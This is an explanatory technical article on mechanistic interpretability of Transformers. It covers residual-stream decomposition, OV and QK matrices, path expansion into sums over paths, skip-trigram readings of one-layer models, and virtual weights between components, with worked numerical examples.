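# Path expansion and virtual weights in Transformers

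## The Transformer as a graph of components that read and write

A Transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given a text, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It does this in a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. Because the layers add, an analyst can use path expansion to multiply out the whole network, like brackets in algebra, into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. The analyst can also link any two parts of the network with a single matrix, called a virtual weight, however many layers lie between them. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out the two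 techniques together in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and noted that most of the mathematics already existed in earlier work.

### One token through the network

Take GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use as a standard specimen. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives the sizes: 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and 768 numbers to represent each one inside the model. The embedding matrix W_E has one column of 768 numbers per vocabulary token, and the model looks up the column for the token at hand. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that depends on the token's position in the text.)

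Those 768 numbers are the starting state of the *residual stream*, the vector that the network keeps at each token position. At any depth, this vector equals the embedding plus everything the previous layers have added.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. The attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, go first and bring in information from the stream at the current and earlier positions, but never later ones, because GPT-2 is a "decoder-only" model. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final stream vector into 50,257 logits, one raw score per vocabulary token. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and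 divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

At any one position, then,

x_final = x_0 + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs),

where x_0 is the embedding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive this by unrolling the layer-by-layer updates. Multiplication by W_U distributes over the sum, so the logits are a sum as well, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as one share for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. That is still short of a path expansion, because the output of a late head depends on what earlier components added.

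Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel. A component *reads* by multiplying the stream by a matrix and *writes* by adding a vector to it, and the stream itself computes nothing. What a component writes stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads delete information this way. Single coordinates of the stream have no special meaning, because the model behaves exactly the same if the space is rotated and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match.

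The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons (the numbers between its two matrices) as the stream has dimensions, so after 25 layers, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This is a large part of why Elhage and colleagues prefer to study the contributions separately rather than study the stream vector directly.

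The first derivations leave out the MLP layers, the layer normalisation that real models apply before each read, and all bias terms (constants added after a matrix multiplication). Analysts decompose a network because its output alone does not show which of its many unlabelled weights produced it, whereas they can examine a sum of separate terms piece by piece.

### Heads add independently

For every position j, an attention head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j, which has 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. For each position i, it then takes a weighted average of the value vectors, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. A_ij is the weight on position j in the average for position i, and the matrix of these weights, A, is the head's *attention pattern*. An output matrix then turns r_i into a vector as wide as the residual stream.

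The original description of the Transformer handles that last step for all heads at once. It stacks their result vectors into one long vector and multiplies by one large output matrix, which seems to tie the heads together. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into side-by-side blocks, one per head, and the tie disappears:

[W_O^1 W_O^2 …] · [r^1; r^2; …] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + …

As a check, suppose two heads produce one number each, r^1 = 3 and r^2 = 2, and their output blocks are the columns (1, 2) and (0, −1). The stacked version multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, −1) by the vector (3, 2), which gives (3, 4). The separate version gives the same result, 3·(1, 2) + 2·(0, −1) = (3, 4).

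Stacking is therefore a convenience for hardware, which runs one big multiplication faster than many small ones. Mathematically, each head runs independently and adds its own vector to the stream. This remains true in newer designs such as grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses. Several heads share key and value matrices, but each head still adds its own output to the stream.

### What a head moves: A ⊗ W_OV

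Putting the steps together, the output of a head at position i is

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

The two matrices W_O and W_V always occur side by side, so one can multiply them into a single *OV matrix*, W_OV = W_O W_V. It fixes what the head writes when it takes information from a given position. Elhage and colleagues then write the whole head as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x,

where x now stands for the full array of stream vectors, one per position. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product. Here it needs only a plain reading: the factor on the left acts across positions and the factor on the right acts within each position. The three steps of the head are Id ⊗ W_V (transform each vector, leave positions alone), A ⊗ Id (mix positions, leave the vectors' coordinates alone) and Id ⊗ W_O. Products of such terms multiply left with left and right with right, and the identity matrices drop out, which leaves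 A ⊗ W_O W_V. In ordinary matrix notation, with the stream vectors as the columns of a matrix X, the same expression is W_OV X A^T. Readers who turn to Ferrando and colleagues will find the matrices in the opposite order, because they use row vectors.

A toy attention head illustrates this separation. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the text has two tokens, with x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0, 1). Let W_V = [2 0], so the head reads only the first coordinate and doubles it, and let W_O be the column (0, 1), so it writes only to the second. Position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.75 and to itself with weight 0.25. Applying W_OV first turns x_1 into (0, 2) and x_2 into (0, 0), and their weighted average is (0, 1.5). Averaging first gives (0.75, 0.25), which W_OV also turns into (0, 1.5). The order doesn't matter because averaging acts across positions, while W_OV acts on the coordinates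 within each position. The head adds (0, 1.5) to the stream at position 2, which becomes (0, 2.5).

In GPT-2 small, W_OV is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because all the information it carries passes through the 64 numbers of the value vector. Most of the computation in multiplying by the full matrix would be unnecessary, so the combined form is used only for analysis.

### Where a head looks, and freezing it

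The attention pattern comes from a second pair of matrices. The head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i for the position that receives information and a key k_j = W_K x_j for each position that might supply it. The score of the pair is their dot product, x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. Again the two matrices always occur together, and their product is the *QK matrix*, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. In one line,

A = softmax(x^T W_QK x).

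The softmax is applied to each row after excluding later positions, so the weights on the remaining positions are positive and sum to one. In practice, models also divide the scores by the square root of the head size, but this constant can be folded into W_QK. W_QK determines the score for each pair of positions, and W_OV determines what passes between them.

A head would be a linear map if A were fixed, but A depends on x, so doubling the input need not double the output. In the toy head above, suppose the score between positions 2 and 1 is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and the score of position 2 with itself is 0. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If x_1 doubles to (2, 0), the first score also doubles, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the head writes (0, 3.6) rather than (0, 3), which would be exactly double its original output.

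Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment that runs the model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses these recorded patterns instead of the ones the heads would compute. With this *frozen attention*, the patterns are constants, so the toy head writes exactly (0, 3) for the doubled input, and the logits of a model with only attention layers become a linear function of the tokens. The frozen model and the real one agree exactly on the original input.

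However, the linear function applies only to that one text, because a different text has different attention patterns and therefore a different linear function. Freezing the patterns also leaves out why a head attended to the positions it did. In models with more than one layer, that question can be the more interesting one, because earlier heads help to form the queries and keys of later ones.

### The component graph

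Because writes to the residual stream are additive, the network can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. The nodes are the *components*: the embedding, each attention head, each MLP layer and the unembedding. An arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another when the second reads what the first has written. At each position, a component's input is [exactly the sum of the embedding and all earlier writes], so every component has an edge to every later one, across any number of layers. The edges represent the residual stream, which has no node of its own.

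*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses the same exact decomposition to list every possible writer and reader in a model. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edge joins them, but an MLP layer does read from the heads in its own layer. Each head reads the stream three times, through W_Q, W_K and W_V, so *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) draws three separate edges from each earlier component to each head. Softmax and the MLP's nonlinear function stay inside the nodes.

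A model with two layers, two heads in each and no MLP layers is small enough to count by hand:

| Reader | Earlier writes it can read | Reads of each | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads in layer 1 | embedding | 3 | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 |
| Two heads in layer 2 | embedding, two layer-1 heads | 3 | 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 |
| Unembedding | embedding, four heads | 1 | 5 |

That makes 29 edges among six nodes. Adding an MLP layer after each attention layer raises the total to 46. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 edges, of which 28,512 run from head to head. The count depends heavily on what is treated as a node. When Wang treats every MLP neuron as a separate reader and writer, the same model has about 630 million candidate pairs. Researchers call a subgraph that accounts for a particular behaviour a *circuit*,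 and much of the work on circuits consists of finding the few edges that matter.

The edges exist because the stream is a plain sum, which is no longer true in some recent models. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes language models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters that keep several parallel streams. Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as its input, and the model remixes the streams between layers, with weights that depend on the input. An early write therefore reaches a late reader only after passing through every remixing in between. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. In their experiments on a 781-million-parameter model of this kind, they recorded the mixing weights on one run and held them fixed on the next, applying the same idea as frozen attention.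 Once the mixing is fixed, the state of the streams is again a sum of earlier writes, each multiplied by a known matrix.

### The position graph

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) uses a different graph of the same network. In this position graph, a node is the stream vector at one token position and one depth. An edge is an operation that carries a vector into the next state: a head's transfer from one position to another, an MLP update, or the stream's own value passing through unchanged. A head is a single node in the component graph but a family of edges in the position graph, one for each pair of positions it can connect. Edges in the position graph join only neighbouring depths, so a write that skips ten layers has to travel along a pass-through edge at each of them.

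The position graph grows with the length of the text. For 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, Kervadec and colleagues give 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. Most of the edges are attention edges. The 100 positions form 5,050 pairs in which the source is not later than the target, so 32 heads produce 161,600 attention edges in each layer except the last, where only the final position counts. The component graph of a model with the same number of layers and heads has about 1.6 million edges by Li and Janson's formula, regardless of text length.

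An intermediate version copies the component graph at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one set of short prompts, about 18 times as many as without positions. Path expansion uses the component graph without positions, and the attention patterns of the heads along a route show which token the information came from.

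## Expanding the network into a sum over paths

An attention-only Transformer with frozen attention patterns is a product of linear maps: the embedding, one map for each layer, and the unembedding. Each layer's map is a sum, because the layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream. Path expansion applies the distributive law to this product of sums. In ordinary algebra, (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, and each term on the right takes either the 1 or the letter from each bracket. In a Transformer, the 1 is the residual stream passing a layer unchanged and the letters are heads, so each term is a path from the input tokens to the output logits.

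### No layers: the direct path

Elhage and colleagues start with a model that has no layers at all, only an embedding and an unembedding. Let t stand for the text in one-hot form: one vector per position, with a 1 in the entry for the token at that position and a 0 in every other entry. The logits are

T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t.

The identity on the left of the ⊗ means that no information moves between positions, so the model must predict the next token from the current one alone. At best, it can match *bigram* statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Training pushes W_U W_E towards the logarithms of those frequencies. The product can only approximate them, because the table of all token pairs has about 50,000 rows and columns, while the product has a rank of at most 768 in a model as wide as GPT-2 small. Levy and Goldberg found in 2014 that many early word embeddings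 similarly amount to a factorisation of a table of log-likelihoods.

The product W_U W_E appears again as one term in the expansion of every Transformer. This term is the *direct path*, on which a token's embedding passes along the residual stream to the unembedding without entering any layer. In a larger model, the direct path no longer has to match the bigram statistics by itself, since other terms also predict part of them. Elhage and colleagues find that it often captures bigrams that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The name "unembedding" is a little misleading, because if W_U really undid W_E, the direct path would predict that every token repeats itself.

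### One layer

A layer of attention heads puts one bracket between the embedding and the unembedding:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E).

The factors act from right to left. The Id in the middle bracket carries the stream past the layer. Multiplying out gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

A layer with 12 heads gives 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for the path through each head. For the path through head h, the product W_U W_OV^h W_E determines how a token changes the logits when the head attends to its position.

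### Two layers

A second layer adds a second bracket, to the left of the first because it acts later:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_k A^k ⊗ W_OV^k) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E),

where h runs over the heads of layer 1 and k over those of layer 2. Taking one item from each bracket in every possible way gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E
+ Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
+ Σ_k A^k ⊗ (W_U W_OV^k W_E)
+ Σ_k Σ_h (A^k A^h) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^k W_OV^h W_E).

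The first three lines have the same form as the terms of a one-layer model. In the last line, which is new, head h moves information into some position, and head k then reads it there and moves it on. With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 13 × 13 = 169 terms. Ferrando and colleagues write out the same four kinds of term for a model with one head per layer, but omit the attention patterns.

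The product A^k A^h is also an attention pattern. Suppose that in a two-token text, head h at position 2 gives weights 0.75 and 0.25 to positions 1 and 2, and head k at position 2 gives each position 0.5. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weights are (1, 0). The combined weights at position 2 are 0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0.75, 0.25) = (0.875, 0.125), which sum to one.

This sum has no term for layer 1's influence on where head k attends. Layer-1 heads help form k's queries and keys, so a layer-1 head could matter a great deal through this influence alone. Expanding the attention scores exposes this effect, which induction heads depend on.

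### Four paths through two heads

A text of one token makes the arithmetic short. The only position attends to itself with weight 1, whatever the scores are, so the attention patterns drop out. Let the stream have two dimensions, let W_E and W_U be identity matrices, and let each layer have one head, with OV matrices

W_1 = [[0, 0], [1, 0]] and W_2 = [[0, 2], [0, 0]],

each written as a list of rows. Head 1 copies the first coordinate into the second. Head 2 doubles the second coordinate and writes the result into the first. The token's embedding is x = (1, 0).

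Running the model in the usual way, head 1 reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1), and the stream becomes (1, 1). Head 2 reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 0), and the stream ends at (3, 1). The expansion reaches the same place by four separate routes:

| Path | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | x | (1, 0) |
| Head 1 only | W_1 x | (0, 1) |
| Head 2 only | W_2 x | (0, 0) |
| Head 1, then head 2 | W_2 W_1 x | (2, 0) |
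| Sum | | (3, 1) |

Head 2 reads only the second coordinate, which is zero until head 1 writes to it, so head 2's output for this token comes entirely through head 1. The breakdown by component from the previous section would attribute (2, 0) to head 2 without showing where it came from. The path expansion splits that output into (0, 0) from the embedding and (2, 0) from head 1.

With the same weights, different paths can contribute for another token. For x = (0, 1), head 1 writes nothing, so the two-head path contributes zero. Head 2 reads the embedding directly and writes (2, 0), and the output is (2, 1).

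The table also shows why deleting heads one at a time can mislead. Deleting head 1 reduces the original output from (3, 1) to (1, 0), a loss of (2, 1), because it removes both head 1's own path and the two-head path. Deleting head 2 instead gives a loss of (2, 0). The two losses add up to (4, 1), although the heads together added only (2, 1) to the embedding. The two-head path needs both heads, so its contribution is counted in both losses.

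### The general theorem

The same expansion works at any depth. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved the general form in *Attention is not all you need* (2021). Elhage and colleagues, who published their framework later, credit them with deriving the same structure. Dong and colleagues wanted instead to know why deep stacks of attention layers work at all, given that without residual connections the vectors at all positions quickly become identical. They proved this convergence by following single paths through the network. They credit Veit and colleagues, who in 2016 described residual networks as collections of paths of different lengths.

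Take a model with L attention layers of H heads each. In each layer l, a path chooses an index h_l between 0 and H. The indices 1 to H stand for the heads, and 0 means that the path skips the layer. To make the notation uniform, set A^0 = Id and W_OV^0 = Id, so that skipping a layer is the same as passing through a "head" that changes nothing. The final stream is then

x_final = Σ (A^{h_L} ⋯ A^{h_1}) ⊗ (W_OV^{h_L} ⋯ W_OV^{h_1}) x_0,

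where the sum runs over every sequence of choices (h_1, …, h_L). Putting W_U in front and W_E behind turns it into a formula for the logits. (Dong and his co-authors use row vectors, so their weight matrices stand in the opposite order.)

The stream after layer l is, by the definition of index 0, the sum over h from 0 to H of (A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) applied to the stream after layer l − 1. Substituting the same expression for the stream after each earlier layer, back to the embedding, gives the full sum over paths. Elhage and colleagues also mention treating the stream as an "identity attention head", but they keep it as a separate term in their equations because its properties differ from those of a real head.

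In this setting, a bias adds the same vector at every position. Each row of an attention pattern sums to one, so averaging identical vectors with it returns the same vector. The same is true of products of patterns. Dong and colleagues can therefore combine the contributions of all the network's biases, along every path, into one vector that is added at each position and does not depend on the text.

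In each term, the product of OV matrices is fixed once training ends, so an analyst can compute it without running the model, while the product of attention patterns changes with the text. Each term adds separately to the sum, but the terms are not independent of one another, because the paths share heads and all their attention patterns come from the same tokens.

### Counting the paths

The *length* of a path is the number of heads it passes through. A path of length l uses l of the L layers and one of the H heads in each, so there are C(L, l) · H^l such paths, where the binomial coefficient C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers from L. The total over all lengths is (H + 1)^L, because at each layer a path either passes through one of the H heads or skips the layer.

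The model from the previous section with two layers of two heads, whose component graph has 29 edges, has only 3 × 3 = 9 paths in its logits. The numbers look different for 12 layers of 12 heads, the dimensions of GPT-2 small if one ignores its MLP layers:

| Path length | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 11 | about 8.9 × 10^12 |
| 12 | about 8.9 × 10^12 |
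| All lengths | about 2.3 × 10^13 |

Paths of length 11 and 12 account for about 77% of the total, while paths of length two or less make up about four in ten billion. Dong and colleagues plotted the distribution for several well-known architectures and found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was the most heavily weighted towards long paths. With 96 layers of 96 heads, it has about 5 × 10^190 paths. These counts don't measure how much the long paths contribute to the output, which has to be determined empirically.

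A computer can run the 12-layer model easily because it adds the paths together before applying each layer, rather than following them one by one. After layer 1, the stream vector at each position is the sum of 13 paths, and after layer 2 it is the sum of 169. A head in layer 3 processes all 169 together by operating once on that vector. The whole run takes 144 head operations, one for each head. Following each path separately would repeat the same operations, for a total of about 2.6 × 10^14. In the two-by-two example, the ordinary run required two head operations, and computing the table of paths required four.

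*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* points out that multiplying the same tensors in different orders gives the same answer, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of tensors in one order and only linearly in another. Elhage and colleagues say that running the expanded version of a Transformer would be "horribly slow". Analysts use the expansion to describe the model, and multiply out the weights only along the paths that interest them.

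### Reading a one-layer model as skip-trigrams

In a one-layer model the list of terms is short enough to examine in full. The attention patterns also expand easily, because the heads read nothing but embeddings. Each head then comes down to two tables whose rows and columns are tokens:

- The QK table, W_E^T W_QK W_E, has a row for each *destination* token (the present one, which receives information) and a column for each *source* token (which might supply it). An entry is the attention score of that pair.
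- The OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, has a column for each source token and a row for each possible next token. An entry is the amount by which the source raises or lowers that token's logit if the head attends to it fully.

These tables and the direct path make up the whole model. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong (2025) writes the logits of a one-layer attention-only model as an exact formula in terms of these tables alone, leaving out positions as well as normalisation and biases.

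A source, a destination and a next token form a *skip-trigram*, written "A … B C". The head attends from B to an earlier A and adjusts the probability that C comes next. Elhage and colleagues found skip-trigrams by searching the tables for large entries. One example is "Israel … K nes". Israel's parliament is the Knesset, and the tokenizer splits that word into pieces.

Another example arises because tokenizers usually attach a space to the front of a word. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it may split into "R" and "alph". Some heads handle this split by attending from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raising the logit of "alph".

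A few heads attend mainly based on distance, which a table of token pairs cannot show. One, for example, attends to either the present token or the previous one. These models add position information only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so the OV tables still involve only tokens, while the QK side needs extra terms for position.

The tables are also huge, with about 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A head of size 64 limits the rank of both its tables to 64, so about 6.4 million numbers are enough to determine every entry in a table. A person still cannot read a whole table, so analysts need ways to summarise it.

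### Testing whether a head copies

A search for the largest entries showed that most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. In a copying head, the OV table makes a source token raise its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK table restricts attention to source tokens that could plausibly follow the current token. This is a primitive way of learning from context, since a token that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again where it would fit.

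Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying automatically. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. For an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means that the combination raises its own logits. The combination might be a set of plural words that make one another more likely, with singular words weighted negatively. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, and the OV tables of untrained models fit this pattern. In the trained one-layer model, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with the researchers' inspection of the tables by hand.

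The calculation takes less compute than the size of the OV table suggests. For any two matrices P and Q whose products in both orders exist, PQ and QP have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The OV table is the product of W_U W_O, which is tall and narrow, and W_V W_E, which is short and wide. Multiplying them in the reverse order gives a 64-by-64 matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues as the table, which has 2.5 billion entries. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) also bases a spectral analysis on the vocabulary-sized QK and OV tables, for small models that learn to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

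Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV table

M = [[−1, −4], [2, 5]].

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 3, both positive, but its first column is (−1, 2), so attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) and (1, −1), are not at right angles. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 5 = 4, and each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own logit. A positive sum therefore means only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

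Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof. They also looked at the diagonal directly, and considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures agreed, but the researchers did not think any of them fully captured copying, partly because the concept is vague. For example, in somewhat larger models they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the tokens themselves.

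### Errors that follow from the two tables

A head stores its skip-trigrams in two tables. The QK table relates the source token to the destination token, and the OV table relates the source token to the next token, but neither relates all three. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) · f_2(a, c). Some combinations of skip-trigrams do not fit that form.

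Their example is the word "keep", which begins both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose a head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 when the present token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and suppose the OV entries of "keep" are 4 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". The head then makes these contributions:

| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| keep … at | 1.6 | 1.2 |

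Correct predictions require large numbers at the top left and bottom right and small ones elsewhere. One head cannot produce this pattern, because each row is a multiple of the same pair of OV entries. If the head raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", it must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". Changing the numbers can change the size of this error but cannot remove it.

The direct path can partly compensate, for instance by raising the logit of "bay" whenever the present token is "at", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came before. A second head works better, because one head can attend to "keep" from "in" and raise "mind" while the other attends to it from "at" and raises "bay". *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes what happens when more skip-trigrams share a source than there are heads. The model cannot give each skip-trigram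 its own head, so it may use superposition, in which several heads represent the skip-trigrams jointly.

Elhage and colleagues think the trade-off is probably good for the model, since the correct predictions help more than the wrong ones hurt. They found such errors very common in the expanded weights, though they chose their published examples partly for interest and did not measure how much the errors reduce accuracy. The finding matters mainly because the shape of the formula directly explains behavior that would be hard to explain from the model's output, such as an odd preference for "keep in bay".

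### How far the tables amount to understanding

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding the weights of a giant linear regression, or a large database that one knows how to query. No part of the algorithm remains mysterious, and one can work out any prediction from the tables, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in mind at once.

Size is only part of the problem, because even a tiny table can be hard to read. Wong builds a head that stores where three people were born and where they live. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The input is a name followed by a relation, and the head divides its attention equally between the two. Its OV table, turned on its side so that each source token has a row, is:

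| Source token | Effect on "Malaysia" | Effect on "Singapore" |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

All six predictions are correct. For "Colin born_in", the head averages (4, 0) and (0, 2) to get (2, 1), so the model predicts Malaysia. For "Astrid born_in", the average is (0, 1), so it predicts Singapore. Astrid's row in the table is empty, and anyone who looked only there would conclude that the head stores nothing about her. The model still answers correctly about her because "born_in" favours Singapore by default and "lives_in" favours Malaysia. The entries for Bernard and Colin are large enough to override these defaults.

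Wong concludes that the vocabulary-sized tables are a better place to look for facts than the raw weights, because facts can sit directly in them, but that a table need not resemble the facts it encodes. Many different tables can also produce the same predictions. In this example, a trained model would probably put some of the values in the direct path, since the relation is the present token and the direct path can supply a default for it just as well.

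Similar trade-offs occur between heads. Elhage and colleagues note that a head may have a zero weight where one would expect a large one because another head already attends to the same token. There is also no agreed way to compare QK entries across destination tokens. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores in the same row, so adding 10 to every score in one row would not change the attention pattern.

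The softmax also limits the comparison with linear regression. A weight in a linear regression has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. The same is true of the direct path, and of the OV table once the attention weights are fixed. But attention weights must sum to one, so a source token gets less attention when a competing token is present. Suppose a head at the token "K" attends only to "Israel" and adds 4 to the logit of "nes". If the text also contains "Kansas", with an attention score higher by 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) and no effect on "nes" in the OV table, the weight on "Israel" drops from 1 to 0.1. The skip-trigram's contribution to the logit of "nes" then drops from 4 to 0.4.

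Elhage and colleagues acknowledge only in a side note that the attention pattern depends on every earlier token. Because of this dependence, even one layer with suitable attention scores can respond to combinations of earlier tokens, which a list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths cannot do. Such a list approximates the model, and its accuracy depends on which tokens tend to occur together in the texts the model reads. The exact description consists of the tables and the softmax, and the tables alone do not show which skip-trigrams will be active in a given text.

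## Virtual weights between components

Every term of the path expansion is a chain of matrices, and one can bracket the chain in pairs. For the path through head h in layer 1 and then head k in layer 2,

W_U W_OV^k W_OV^h W_E = (W_U W_O^k) (W_V^k W_O^h) (W_V^h W_E).

Each bracket contains one component's read matrix multiplied by an earlier component's write matrix. This product is the *virtual weight* between the two components. The brackets link the embedding to h, h to k, and k to the unembedding, so each corresponds to one edge of the component graph. An analyst can measure how strongly two components are connected by computing the product for their edge, without considering the rest of the expansion.

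### Entries, rank and norm

Suppose the earlier component has computed a vector a, such as a head's 64-number average of value vectors or the activations of an MLP layer's neurons. It adds W_O^(earlier) a to the stream. The later component multiplies the whole stream by its reading matrix W_I^(later), and because the stream is a sum, the result contains the term

W_I^(later) W_O^(earlier) a.

The virtual weight W_I^(later) W_O^(earlier) therefore acts like an ordinary weight matrix between the two components, even if dozens of layers separate them.

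Each entry in a virtual weight matrix is the dot product of a direction the later component reads and a direction the earlier one writes. If a neuron writes along (1, 2, 0) and a later neuron reads along (3, −1, 5), their entry is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, so each unit of activation in the earlier neuron adds 1 to the later neuron's input. If the entry were negative, activation in the earlier neuron would reduce that input.

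Single entries of a virtual weight are worth reading for neurons. Ferrando and colleagues explain that individual neurons are more likely to have their own meaning because an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The 64 coordinates of a head's value vector could be rotated inside the head and the rotation undone in W_O. This would change every entry of the virtual weight but not the head's behaviour, so the rank and norm are more useful for heads.

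The rank of a virtual weight is the number of independent signals that can pass through it. In GPT-2 small, the rank is at most 64 between two attention heads. The virtual weight between two MLP layers, which have 3,072 neurons each, has about 9.4 million entries, but its rank is at most 768, the width of the residual stream.

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the overall strength of the connection. The raw norm can be misleading because doubling a head's W_O and halving its W_V doubles the head's virtual weight with every later reader, even though W_OV and the head's behaviour stay the same.

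### Why the product matters more than the coordinates

Rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that touch it, changes the coordinates but not the virtual weights. If R is a rotation, every writing matrix W_O becomes R W_O and every reading matrix W_I becomes W_I R^T. Since R^T R is the identity,

(W_I R^T)(R W_O) = W_I W_O.

For example, suppose one component writes along (0, 1) and another reads along (0, 2), so their virtual weight is 2. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (−0.71, 0.71) and (−1.41, 1.41), whose dot product is still 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who looked at each coordinate separately would wrongly think that the signal had weakened in the second coordinate and that a new one had appeared in the first.

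### The products for heads, neurons and logits

An attention head reads the stream in three ways, so an earlier component has three virtual weights with it. An MLP layer reads once, through the first of its two matrices, here W_in, and writes through the second, W_out. In GPT-2 small the products have these sizes:

| Writer → reader | Virtual weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Head → later head's queries | W_Q W_O | 64 × 64 |
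| Head → later head's keys | W_K W_O | 64 × 64 |
| Head → later head's values | W_V W_O | 64 × 64 |
| Head → neurons | W_in W_O | 3,072 × 64 |
| Neurons → later neurons | W_in W_out | 3,072 × 3,072 |
| Token embeddings → neurons | W_in W_E | 3,072 × 50,257 |
| Neurons → logits | W_U W_out | 50,257 × 3,072 |

The last two products have tokens on one side, which makes them easier to interpret. A row of W_in W_E lists how much each vocabulary token excites or inhibits one neuron, and a column of W_U W_out lists how much that neuron raises or lowers each logit. Elhage and colleagues point out that the second list gives the whole effect of a neuron in the last MLP layer, because no later layer can alter its output. (They leave out normalisation here.)

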